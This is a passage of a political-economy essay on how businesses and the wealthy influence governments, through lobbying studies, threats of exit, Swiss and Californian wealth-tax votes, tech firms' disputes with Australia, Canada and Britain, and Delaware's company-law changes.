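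This is hard to reconcile with Lindblom's argument, which should be strongest for measures that affect investment broadly. One possible defence is that politicians had already dropped the proposals that frightened them most. If Congress abandoned a ten-point rise in company tax because it feared for investment, then passed a two-point rise against the Chamber's wishes, a count of wins and losses would record only a defeat for business. A researcher would need early drafts of the bills to test this defence.

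Money does not seem to decide such contests either. Woll's American Affairs essay describes a study of nearly a hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues, in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no link between money and policy change. Rich and poor groups often joined the same coalition, and both sides had well-funded groups. The American system also makes any change difficult, which helps companies that want to keep an existing tax break.

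### What lobbying buys

Claims Journal's *Study* (2012) reported research on 943 large American companies, which found that the more a company spent on politics between 1998 and 2008, the worse it performed on average. This does not show that lobbying wastes money, because a company may spend more on lobbyists when it is already in trouble, perhaps with a regulator. To measure what lobbying achieves, researchers need cases where a company's lobbying changes for reasons unrelated to its business.

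*Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying* (Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina, 2026) uses the moves of members of Congress between committees to estimate what companies gain from lobbying. Companies tend to keep donating to the same politicians. When one of these politicians joins a new committee, the companies start lobbying on that committee's subjects. The moves had no effect on connected companies that didn't lobby, which suggests that the moves mattered only through lobbying. For listed companies between 2000 and 2016, 10% more lobbying raised sales by about 1.1% and spending on buildings and equipment by 1.4%.

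These effects are large. For a company with sales of $2 billion and a lobbying budget of $1 million, spending an extra $100,000 on lobbying would bring in about $22 million in sales. If the company kept 5% of that as profit, it would earn $1.1 million, or $11 for every extra dollar spent. Yet reported lobbying spending in Washington was only $3.4 billion in 2018, which is hard to explain if every company could earn such returns. The estimate comes from companies whose lobbying changed when a politician they supported changed committees, and a company without such connections might gain much less.

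Buzard, Canen and Saiegh, in *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty* (2025), also found that returns vary greatly. They studied about 2,500 listed companies before the 2020 presidential election, using the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Options cost more when investors expect the share price to move a lot. An election is a single event, so it accounts for more of the movement expected over 30 days than over 60. By comparing option prices for the two periods, they estimated how much investors expected the election to move each company's shares.

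The expected movement averaged about 3%. It was between 11.5% and 21.8% smaller for companies that lobbied, after adjustments for other differences. However, Buzard and colleagues estimated that lobbying was worth its cost for only about a third of companies, because a few gained a great deal and extra spending soon stopped helping. Structural power could also explain some of the reduction in risk. An election is less dangerous for a large employer if neither party dares to upset it, and large employers also lobby more. The adjustments included company size, but dependence on one company is harder to measure.

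Another approach is to study what happens when lobbying becomes harder, as it did when Congress tightened the rules in 2007. *How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most* (2020) found that shares in companies that lobbied did worse than the market around the time the law passed, and that shares in the heaviest spenders fell further. If the government had favoured these companies only because it needed their investment, the law should have made little difference to their share prices.

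### Interviews with Australian lobbyists

Bell and Hindmoor interviewed 25 people in 2021 who handled government relations for large Australian companies. They wanted to know how often lobbyists use power, which depends on threats or offers, and how often they use influence, meaning sincere persuasion. The lobbyists said they mostly tried to persuade. They spent years building trust with ministers and officials, accepted the general direction of government policy, and presented their requests as good for the public. One said that a business with power over the government probably wouldn't need to lobby.

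Companies turned to threats later, if at all. One lobbyist called a public campaign "the nuclear button", and another said it would end relationships a company had spent years building. In 2010 Australia's Labor prime minister, Kevin Rudd, proposed a tax on very high mining profits. When persuasion failed, mining companies ran an aggressive advertising campaign. Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, who weakened the tax. But bullying can backfire. A federal minister recalled that a chief executive who ranted in his office and threatened him politically got little help afterwards.

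Professional lobbyists have an incentive to describe their work as persuasion. Bell and Hindmoor found them credible, but acknowledge they could not check whether the lobbyists believed their own arguments. The pattern may differ in the United States, where one interviewee with experience of both countries described lobbying as much more aggressive.

A larger problem is that the interviews cover only the lobbyists, not the ministers they lobby. Suppose a lobbyist explains that a new rule would cost jobs. The lobbyist believes it and makes no threat, but the minister agrees to change the rule because the company could close a plant in a marginal seat. The lobbyist would truthfully report persuading a minister who was in fact responding to structural power. Bell and Hindmoor accept that lobbying can take place in the "shadow" of power in this way. To find out how often it does, researchers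 would have to ask the ministers, as Fairfield did in Latin America.

### Why low spending is ambiguous

The lobbyist who said that powerful businesses wouldn't need to lobby identified the main difficulty with lobbying data. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) shows this difficulty clearly in a formal model. An agency proposes a regulation, and an industry that wants no regulation then lobbies to weaken it. Lobbying costs the industry money and is unpleasant for the agency. The agency knows this when it writes its proposal.

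Suppose the agency would like regulation with a strength of 10. If lobbying costs the industry α times the square of its effort, and each unit of effort costs the agency β, the final strength is 10 − β ÷ 2α, or zero if that is negative. The industry's effort is the final strength divided by α. (This leaves out Congress, which can limit the agency's choices in the full model.)

| Cost of lobbying to the industry (α) | Cost of being lobbied to the agency (β) | Agency's proposal | Final strength | Lobbying effort |
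|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The industry lobbies hardest in the first row and gains nothing, because the agency has asked for twice what it wanted and lets the industry bargain it down. In the third row the industry gets everything it wants without lobbying. In the last row it hardly lobbies because lobbying is too expensive, and it gets nothing. A researcher who saw only the lobbying records would find almost no activity in either of these two rows.

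The agency in this model fears lobbying rather than a loss of investment, so the industry has instrumental power over the agency that it never has to use. But the same reasoning applies to a minister who fears that a factory will close, because each concession the minister makes in advance leaves the company with less to ask for.

According to *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis* (Macartney, Howarth and James, 2020), critics of Lindblom object that companies would not spend so much time and money on lobbying if they were privileged. One answer is that a government can depend on a company without knowing exactly what the company wants. A mayor may be desperate to keep a car factory but not know which road junction its lorries need. Companies also lobby against one another, which has little to do with whether business as a whole is privileged.

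Macartney and colleagues call the underlying problem observational equivalence, meaning that structural and instrumental power can lead to the same policy. A law that favours business is therefore poor evidence for either kind of power, and so is low spending on lobbying.

### Changing one kind of power at a time

A better test would start with a sudden change in some companies' ability to leave. Suppose a foreign court rules that insurers may serve customers across a border without opening a local office. Insurers can now move their headquarters easily, while nursing homes still have to be near their residents. Over the next three years, the government cuts the tax rate on insurers from 30% to 26% and the rate on nursing homes from 30% to 29%. If no other change affected just one of the two industries, the extra three-point cut is an estimate of what insurers gained from being able to leave.

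The researcher would also have to track lobbying. If insurers lobbied no more than before and got the tax cut before any of them moved, structural power would be the likely explanation. If they lobbied much harder, the ruling might still be the original cause, because ministers take a warning more seriously from a company that can leave. But the three points would then reflect both kinds of power. The ruling must also not result from the insurers' own lobbying, because if they had spent years lobbying for the right to move, they would have created the opportunity themselves.

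The European Union's expansion into low-tax eastern countries came fairly close to this design, because companies near the new members could move there more easily than companies further away. But countries differ in many more ways than two industries under the same government do.

Conversely, researchers can study changes in lobbying that don't make it easier for companies to move, such as the 2007 law and the committee moves in Congress. If a government kept favouring a company after the company's lobbying became much less effective, that would be evidence against lobbying as the explanation. It would not prove that the government feared losing the company, because officials may have agreed with it.

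Both designs depend on something changing, so they would reveal little about a company that has always been able to leave and whose taxes have been low for so long that no official remembers proposing higher ones.

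## Experiments on voters and officials, and votes held under threats to leave

Experiments let researchers create the change that the historical record lacks. Suppose 200 officials read the same draft tax, and a coin toss decides which hundred also read a forecast that firms will leave. If 60 officials keep the tax without seeing the forecast and only 45 keep it after seeing the forecast, the forecast probably changed about 15 decisions. Lobbyists, polls and party loyalty cannot easily explain the gap, because the coin toss spreads them evenly between the groups. However, the officials in the experiment do not risk losing a real factory. A referendum held while firms threaten to leave has real consequences, but nobody can hold it again without the threat.

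### What officials think investors want

More than 160 countries have an agency that tries to attract foreign companies, often with tax breaks. Many of these tax breaks go to companies that would have come anyway. *Explaining deference* (Bauerle Danzman and Slaski 2021) cites a World Bank survey of multinationals in 12 developing countries. Depending on the country, between 58% and 98% of the firms that received incentives said they would have invested without them. At the lower figure, a government pays about 2.4 firms for each one the incentives attract, and at the higher figure it pays 50. These answers are fairly believable, since a firm with a tax break has little reason to call it unnecessary. They are also compatible with the statistical finding that higher taxes go with somewhat less foreign investment, because the minority of firms that do respond to taxes could produce that result.

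To learn why officials still value tax breaks, Bauerle Danzman and Slaski invited more than 600 investment promotion staff to take part in an experiment, and after a year they had 63 respondents. Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary sites and chose the site in each pair that they thought was more likely to attract investment. The sites varied at random in job training grants, help with finding suppliers, help with permits, the length of the tax holiday (zero, five or ten years), and distance from a deep-water port.

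This is a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to measure how much buyers care about price or colour. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate each one's effect. If sites with a ten-year tax holiday won 60% of their contests and sites without one won 45%, the holiday would raise a site's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Becker, Castanho Silva and Lierse have used this method in Germany.

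Bauerle Danzman and Slaski expected tax breaks to matter more to officials who worked closely under a ministry, were judged by the number of deals they closed, or had never worked in business, and the results largely supported these predictions. Governments announce the factories that arrive with a tax break and rarely mention the ones they failed to attract, so officials without business experience remember the successes. A training scheme may do more for investors, but ministers cannot credit it with bringing a particular factory.

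The experiment randomly assigned the sites but not the officials' careers, so a belief in tax breaks may have led some officials to a particular kind of agency. The 63 respondents were also volunteers, and some may have heard of the survey from colleagues. Still, the result for business experience runs against the usual worry that people from business will favour business once in government. Someone who has helped a company choose a site may be harder to frighten with a threat to leave.

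### Mayors who want the credit

Politicians may have a reason to offer tax breaks even if they doubt that tax breaks work. In *Competing for global capital or local voters*, Jensen, Malesky and Walsh (2015) used a database of more than 2,000 incentives from 2010 to 2012 to compare American cities run by a directly elected mayor with cities where an elected council hires a professional manager. Cities with elected mayors were no more likely to offer a firm an incentive, but they offered about 30% more money per project when they did. They were also 9% less likely to require a later check on whether the firm had kept its promises, and 7% less likely to require a cost-benefit analysis.

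Cities chose their own form of government, so this is not an experiment. But the main shift towards managers came before 1936, long before such incentives were common, and few cities have switched since. Jensen and colleagues also weighted the data so that the two groups of cities were similar in other measured ways.

Their explanation is that mayors want credit from voters, who know little about how firms choose sites. A mayor who offers an incentive can say that it brought the firm or, if the firm goes elsewhere, that the city tried. An earlier survey experiment by Jensen, Malesky and others supports this account, because American respondents thought better of governors who offered incentives, whether or not the investment came. A city manager has less to gain, because the council that employs the manager usually understands incentives better than voters do.

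A firm can leave a city with a manager as easily as one with a mayor, so its mobility does not explain the extra 30%, but voters' beliefs about its mobility might. In a 2010 survey that Jensen and colleagues cite, 70% of Americans thought tax incentives were very important in deciding where firms locate. The companies may hardly notice the incentives. In North Carolina, only 30% of surveyed executives at firms that had received incentives knew about them.

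### Warning voters about competition for capital

In an American survey experiment, a warning about competition for capital had little effect on support for higher corporate taxes. If voters shared officials' fears that capital would leave, the warning should have reduced support. 63% of the control group, which read no argument, supported an increase. Support was 12 points higher among people who read an argument about fairness.

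Respondents may have found the warning unconvincing. But most Americans have heard politicians say that high taxes drive companies away, so some of the control group had probably already taken this into account. The experiment measured the effect of one more reminder, and hearing the argument for thirty years could have a much larger effect. The question also concerned companies in general, and respondents who don't worry about losing "capital" might react differently to a warning about the plant where a relative works.

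A finance minister can also take only limited reassurance from support in a survey. Voters might approve of the tax in March and still, as Lindblom expected, blame the government when a factory closes in October. The minister could then be right to anticipate that blame, even if the warning had changed no minds beforehand.

### Two Swiss votes on inheritance

Swiss voters regularly decide on taxes in referendums. In June 2015 they voted on a federal tax of 20% on inheritances above CHF 2 million, with two-thirds of the revenue going to the state pension scheme. An estate of CHF 3 million would have owed CHF 200,000. Most voters would never have paid the tax and could expect to draw a pension, but 71% voted no.

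The political scientists Patrick Emmenegger and Paul Marx argue that business groups played a large part in this result. The groups' warnings, repeated by allied parties and the media, strongly affected how people voted. The warnings were effective in large part because the economy depends on private owners. Business only had to make voters unsure whether the tax would destroy jobs, not prove that it would. It helped opponents that the proposal promised family firms easier terms but left parliament to work out the details.

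The campaign used instrumental power, but it also depended on structural power, since its warning about jobs would have carried little weight if the tax had fallen on a charity or a football club. It is harder to establish how many votes the campaign changed, because people who already intend to vote no are also more likely to agree with such a warning.

The warnings in 2015 were largely about firms that would stay in Switzerland, because heirs might have to sell a family company, or take money out of it, to pay the tax. Ten years later the argument was mainly about rich people moving abroad. The youth wing of the Social Democrats proposed a 50% tax on inheritances and gifts above CHF 50 million to pay for climate policy. Peter Spuhler, the main shareholder of the train manufacturer Stadler Rail, said publicly that the tax would force him to leave the country.

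Officials warned that the tax could cost the state up to CHF 3.6 billion, because rich people who left would stop paying their existing taxes too. The Lausanne economist Marius Brülhart gave a much smaller range. They disagreed mostly about how many rich people would move, which few voters could judge. On 30 November 2025, 78% of voters rejected the tax.

The second tax would have affected far fewer families than the first but won even less support, so voters were probably not just protecting their own inheritances. It is impossible to tell from two votes how much the exit threat contributed, because the second tax also had a rate two and a half times as high and would have funded climate policy instead of pensions.

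### California's billionaire tax

The vote on California's Proposition 40 on 3 November 2026 was much closer. The measure proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires, with 90% of the money going to health care. A health workers' union sponsored it in response to federal cuts. The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so that nobody could avoid it by moving during the campaign. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* predicted a court challenge to this rule.

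Some billionaires moved before the deadline. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the sponsors amended the initiative on 24 November 2025, leaving about five weeks. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had begun moving away by then. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised to stay for eight years unless circumstances changed materially. In return, Meta would give him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

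Two departures can matter a great deal when a few people own much of the wealth. Croucher (2026) reports in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* that Brin, Page, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia hold about 40% of the business wealth of the state's billionaires. Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros, economists at the Hoover Institution, estimated that nearly 30% of the tax base had left before the measure qualified for the ballot.

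Economists disagreed about whether California would gain or lose money:

| Estimate by | Revenue from the tax | Later loss of income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Boll, Saez and Zucman (Saez advised on the measure) | About $100 billion | Minor |
| The state's Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Possibly up to $1 billion a year |
| Rauh and Jaros | About $30 billion | Enough for a net loss of $38.9 billion |

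Departures explain only part of the gap. If 30% of the tax base had left, an estimate of $100 billion would fall to about $70 billion. The remaining $40 billion of the gap must come from other disagreements, perhaps about the size of the fortunes or how much tax their owners would avoid.

Rauh and Jaros's figures imply a loss of roughly $69 billion in income tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman calculate that California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4% of the total. At that rate, the loss would equal more than 21 years of income tax from all of them. Rauh and Jaros must therefore either believe that billionaires pay much more or count their lost taxes over several decades.

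The people who had already left also make these estimates harder to use in deciding how to vote. California had probably lost their income tax whatever the result, so that loss was no reason to vote against the tax, and voters needed to know how many more people would leave if it passed. The residency rule gave those who remained little reason to leave, unless they expected the rule to fail in court or feared that a second tax would follow.

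Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure and warned that it would drive rich people out. He also called for a national minimum tax on the very rich, which they could not avoid by moving to Nevada. His call for a national tax suggests that his fear was genuine, just as the states' attempts at joint action before the New Deal suggest that theirs was. The evidence is weaker in Newsom's case, because he may run for president and could support a national tax without having to pass one. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, which would have given billionaires less reason to leave. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

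Billionaires campaigned against the tax rather than relying on the fear that they would leave. The main opposition committee raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). His donation records place him in Reno, Nevada, so he used both exit and political action. Perhaps he thought California would dispute the date of his move, or wanted to be able to return.

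About 52% of voters rejected Proposition 40. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo the ban. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires put $159 million into the campaign for Proposition 42. The campaign presented the measure as a way to protect pensions and retirement savings.

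On the same day, Californians made permanent a higher income tax on individuals earning more than about $371,000. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a rate of 8.4%. People with high incomes can also move to another state, so these results show that voters sometimes approve taxes on the rich despite the possibility of exit. But the California measure only continued rates that voters already knew, and the campaigns in Washington and Colorado cost far less than the one over Proposition 40.

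### When the owner moves and the firm stays

Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe, but Google's offices did not move with him. When a rich person changes residence, the old state loses income tax on that person's dividends, pay and share sales, whereas a firm's departure may take away jobs, suppliers and the taxes that employees pay. Campaigners often treat a rich person's move as though it meant the firm would leave too. Opponents at one rally against Proposition 40 carried signs that read "Protect our jobs", although the tax fell on people, not companies.

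A study of Scandinavian wealth taxes in the *American Economic Review*, which Croucher describes, found that each percentage point on the top rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Investment fell by only 0.07%, and the value that the economy produced fell by 0.10%. Owners who move abroad can usually keep their shares in a business, and the business continues to operate.

These figures may not apply to California. Someone leaving Sweden to avoid a tax has to change countries, while a Californian only has to move to another state, such as Nevada. The Scandinavian taxes were also annual, whereas Proposition 40 would have taken a larger share of a fortune, but only once. And founders may matter more to young companies than heirs do to old ones. If an entrepreneur moves to Texas and starts the next company there, California loses that company, but the loss doesn't appear in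 the state's statistics.

The state's dependence on billionaires is also less direct than the campaign suggested. California's budget relies on high earners whose incomes rise and fall with share prices. The state's forecasters warn that a sustained fall of more than 20% in the stock market could leave revenue up to $20 billion short, over six times what all the billionaires pay in a year. A collapse of the technology boom would therefore threaten the budget more than a few billionaires moving to Nevada.

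The finance minister should therefore give less weight to an owner's threat to emigrate than to a credible plan to close a plant. The threat matters more where a few people pay a large share of personal taxes, or where the owner also decides where the firm invests next.

### Why surveys and votes can disagree

Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, recalls that Proposition 40 was popular early in the year and then lost support. In an October poll of registered voters, 45% were in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided. The measure lost by roughly 48% to 52%. If nobody else changed their mind, three-quarters of the undecided voted no. Turnout probably contributed too, because older people are more likely to vote and were more opposed to the tax. In the Associated Press's voter poll, reported in ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth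 of billionaires* (2026), most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over opposed it.

The most obvious difference between a campaign and a survey experiment is money. Researchers usually give each argument about the same space, but opponents of the billionaire tax outspent its supporters by about ten to one. Their spending also paid for more than warnings about exit, so the tax's defeat does not show that those warnings persuaded people. In Baig (2026), *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays*, a critic describes the campaign against the tax as an effort to stoke economic fears and confuse voters. Proposition 42 could have cancelled the billionaire tax by winning more votes than it did, even if a majority had approved both.

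Repetition matters too. People in an experiment read a warning once, from a researcher with no stake in the tax, whereas voters in California heard it for months from opponents including the governor, Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association. A voter who distrusts billionaires may still believe a doctor who says that hospitals will suffer if billionaires leave.

Uncertainty also works against any new tax on a ballot, because voting no keeps things as they are. A person can support higher taxes in principle when answering a survey, but at the polls has to accept or reject a whole law, including any badly drafted clauses. Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician from near Sacramento, wanted billionaires to have less money but doubted that "taxing them out of existence is going to work". By Walters's figures, only about a third of the initiatives that have reached California's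 ballot since 1911 became law, and many of the others must have failed without anyone threatening to leave.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment during a real campaign. They might send repeated warnings about departures to some randomly chosen voters, both the warnings and the rival estimates to others, and nothing to a third group. Asking all three groups how they voted would show whether repetition strengthens the warnings' effect and whether the rival estimates weaken it.

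## Technology companies that threaten to leave or promise to invest

A technology company can put pressure on a government by withdrawing a service, even where it employs almost nobody. When a messaging app leaves a country, for example, its users lose it the same day. A technology company can also build its next plant, usually a data centre, somewhere else, as carmakers have long done. Some companies have only one of these kinds of leverage. Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit, has many users in Canada but no plants there to close.

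### Threats to withdraw a service

Four disputes since 2021 began with similar threats and ended differently. In all of them people, not AI systems, decided whether to leave.

| Law or order | Threat | What the companies did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's news bargaining code, 2021 | Google would withdraw its search engine, and Facebook would block news | Google stayed and paid publishers. Facebook blocked news for about a week, then paid too | Passed the code, with changes that helped both companies avoid it |
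| Canada's Online News Act, 2023 | Google and Meta would block news | Google stayed and paid. Meta blocked news | Kept the law, but accepted less from Google than officials had expected |
| British order for access to encrypted data, 2025 | Apple would withdraw security features | Apple withdrew one feature in Britain and challenged the order | Reportedly replaced a worldwide demand with one about British users |
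| Canada's Bill C-22, 2026 | Signal would leave, and Meta might withdraw encrypted services | Neither has carried out its threat, as the bill is not yet law | Narrowed the bill but kept its main powers |

Australia proposed a code to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news on their services, with an arbitrator to set the price if they could not agree. On 18 February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia. It also took down pages belonging to health departments, charities and emergency services, days before the country began vaccinating people against Covid-19. The government then promised to consider any deals a company had already made with publishers before applying the code to it. Facebook restored news, and both companies signed deals, which Rod Sims, the regulator who oversaw the code's design, valued at more than A$200 million a year. By blocking news, Facebook had avoided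 compulsory arbitration, though it still had to pay publishers. Three years later its parent company, Meta, said it would not renew its Australian deals.

Supporters of Canada's law expected the companies to give way again. In *Bill C-22’s Groundhog Day* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa who has criticised both this law and Bill C-22, recalls witnesses assuring senators that Meta and Google were bluffing. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in the summer of 2023 and was still blocking it in 2026. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, although officials had estimated that the law would cost it about C$172 million.

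The Apple dispute concerned an optional setting that encrypts cloud backups so that Apple itself cannot read them. Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access, reportedly to the data of users anywhere in the world. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from Britain instead. The withdrawal was a weak form of pressure because it gave the British police part of what they wanted. Apple can read ordinary backups and hand them over under a warrant. The American government also objected to the order, and in August its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. The Financial Times later reported a new order limited to British users, and Geist wrote in May 2026 that Apple was still fighting the matter before a tribunal.

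### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's government wants to make it easier for police to obtain digital evidence. Bill C-22 would let it require digital services to build in technical means of access and to keep metadata, such as records of when and where someone used a service. The House of Commons passed a version that limits this storage to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026).

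Signal said in May that it would leave Canada rather than weaken its encryption. Global News reported that Apple and Google also warned a parliamentary committee that the lawful access bill could force them to compromise their encryption, though an Apple executive would not say whether the company might withdraw a feature in Canada as it had in Britain. Another executive, quoted in Q107's *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill*, warned of lost investment as well as a lost service. He said his company would have to keep its European customers' data away from Canadian staff and hosting, so business and profits would go elsewhere.

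The government had already dropped its first attempt at such powers, part of a border-security bill, and then accepted dozens of amendments to C-22, as Reevely (2026) reports in *Senators vote to rein in the Liberals’ lawful-access bill*. But C-22 went further than the first bill in one respect, by requiring companies to keep metadata. The government also hurried it through the Commons. On 18 June the bill passed committee, report stage and third reading, with 30 minutes for the committee's line-by-line review, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026).

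In November, while the Senate was considering the bill, Meta said it would consider withdrawing its encrypted services, which include WhatsApp, from Canada if the bill passed without further changes. Meta believed the law would leave users' data exposed to criminals, according to *Meta, hizmetlerini Kanada'dan çekmeyi değerlendiriyor*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber.

A Senate committee approved 11 of 19 proposed amendments that month. Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) reports that the government supported eight of them. The three that went against the government required it to be satisfied that each demand on a company was necessary and proportionate, tightened the definition of the security weaknesses it may not require, and added an annual report. Senators rejected a proposal to make companies keep only the metadata they already collect. A senior police officer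 told them it "becomes problematic" if a company says collecting metadata does not fit its business. Geist concluded that such a company would have to collect the data or leave.

The full Senate voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have stopped the government from using this part of the bill to make companies decrypt messages or weaken their encryption. One supporter of the bill argued that the amendment would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. The title of Geist (2026), *I Obviously Believe It Can*, comes from this senator's answer when a colleague asked how both could be true. The Senate then passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 and returned it to the Commons, which has to decide whether to accept the Senate's changes.

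The companies may have helped to win limits on how the government can use its new powers, but they did not stop it from seeking those powers. The limits are hard to attribute to the companies' threats, because privacy groups and security experts asked for many of the same changes. Gary Anandasangaree, the minister responsible for the bill, said the companies were misinterpreting it. If he believed this, he would have expected them to stay once they saw how the law worked.

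### What made the threats work

A company will leave if complying would cost it more than leaving. Suppose a messaging service earns 50 million a year in one country. Building a way for that country's police to access messages would cost it 10 million a year, and it would lose another 100 million from foreign users who no longer trusted it. Complying would cost 110 million and leaving would cost 50 million, so the service would leave. If the government convinced foreign users that only its own citizens' messages were affected, the service might lose only 20 million abroad. Complying would then cost 30 million, and the service would stay. Like HSBC in 2008, the service can refuse because most of its business is elsewhere.

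Meta lost little by blocking news in Canada. The company said news links made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and outside estimates found that Canadians used Facebook about as much after the block as before. Google had more reason to settle, because a search engine is much less useful without news. Signal has little Canadian income to lose, and people everywhere use it mainly because of its reputation for privacy.

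Governments can more easily resist a company's threat to leave when substitutes are available. When Google threatened to leave Australia, Microsoft told the prime minister that it was ready to expand its own search engine, Bing. If Canadians lost Signal, they could switch to WhatsApp, unless Meta withdrew that too. Signal and Meta could therefore have more leverage together than either has alone, even if they never discussed withdrawing.

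Signal said it would leave Sweden if a similar bill passed there. The bill was still stalled in May 2026, and Geist attributes the long delay to Signal's warning. But the Swedish armed forces, which use Signal for some communications, had also objected to the bill. A government may find it harder to risk a company's departure when its own staff depend on the service.

Angry users do not always blame the government. Many Australians blamed Facebook in 2021, especially for taking down the health and emergency pages. Canadian politicians attacked Meta in August 2023, when people fleeing wildfires could not share news reports on Facebook. But most users apparently did not care much, and the block mostly hurt the publishers the law was supposed to help. After a year, Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and that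 only about a fifth of Canadians knew Meta was blocking news.

A company that switches off a service cannot blame the economy, as an owner who closes a factory can, so it needs a reason that its users will accept. The threats over C-22 could be more damaging to the government than Meta's news block was, because refusing to let the government read private messages may sound like loyalty to users, while refusing to pay newspapers sounds self-interested.

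### Backing from the American government

Canada's digital services tax shows how much more pressure a company's home government can apply. The tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and Canada's budget watchdog expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Three days earlier, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. On 29 June Canada announced that it would scrap the tax, and the talks resumed.

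As with the global minimum tax, no company had to threaten to leave. Google had added a 2.5% surcharge to advertisements shown in Canada, which suggests that it planned to stay and pass on much of the cost. Canada feared losing access to the American market. It sold the United States nearly C$600 billion of goods a year, so a 1% fall in those sales would have cost its exporters about C$6 billion, compared with the roughly C$1.4 billion a year that the tax would have raised.

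The companies had lobbied Washington against the tax for years, using instrumental power over their own government. Washington then used Canada's economic dependence on the United States to get the result the companies wanted. Someone who studied only the companies' investments and lobbying in Canada would miss most of their influence.

American backing varies in strength, however. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration asked Australia to suspend its news code, but the Biden administration did not press the demand during Facebook's block. Britain kept its digital services tax when it agreed a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. A letter from members of Congress is much easier to dismiss than the loss of a trade deal, and when the chairs of two House committees sent one warning about Bill C-22, the Canadian government replied that they had misunderstood the bill.

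### Delaware and the companies that moved on paper

A company can also move its legal home without moving any employees. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, a state of about one million people, and so follow its company law wherever they operate. Incorporation taxes and fees bring the state roughly $2 billion a year, more than a quarter of its revenue.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion. Musk told companies never to incorporate in the state and moved Tesla's legal home to Texas. Other companies, including Dropbox, also left. At the end of January 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was considering a move. Less than two months later Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which makes it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner, and limits which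 internal records they can demand.

Tesla's departure cost Delaware almost nothing directly, because the state charges even the largest companies no more than $250,000 a year. About 80 companies paying the maximum would have to leave before the state lost 1% of its $2 billion. The governor, Matt Meyer, must have feared that many more would follow, and perhaps that start-ups would choose another state from the beginning.

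This was a clear case of anticipated reaction, and the fear was reasonable, since moving a legal home mainly takes a shareholder vote and some legal work. But companies also influenced the law directly. CNBC reported that Meyer's office met with corporate lawyers and with Meta within days of the news that Meta might leave, and lawyers who represent such companies helped draft the bill. The threat of exit probably explains why Delaware acted so quickly, while the lawyers had more influence over the details. Even after the law passed, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz left for Nevada in July 2025, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase announced a move to Texas that November.

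Delaware is an unusual case because incorporation is one of its main industries. A state that earned little from company registrations could have ignored where Meta was incorporated, though it could not have ignored Meta closing its offices there.

### How much governments depend on AI investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to an October 2026 Fortune article, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Tom's Hardware put their spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. The planned total equals a little over 2% of American output, although some of the money goes to other countries and some pays for projects such as Amazon's warehouses.

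Estimates of how much American growth comes from AI investment differ widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, software and similar equipment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% over the first nine months of that year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole of 2025 at "basically zero".

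Imports explain much of the disagreement. When an American company buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to it. Constructing the building that holds the chips does add to GDP, as do the electricians' wages. Furman also pointed out that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have invested more.

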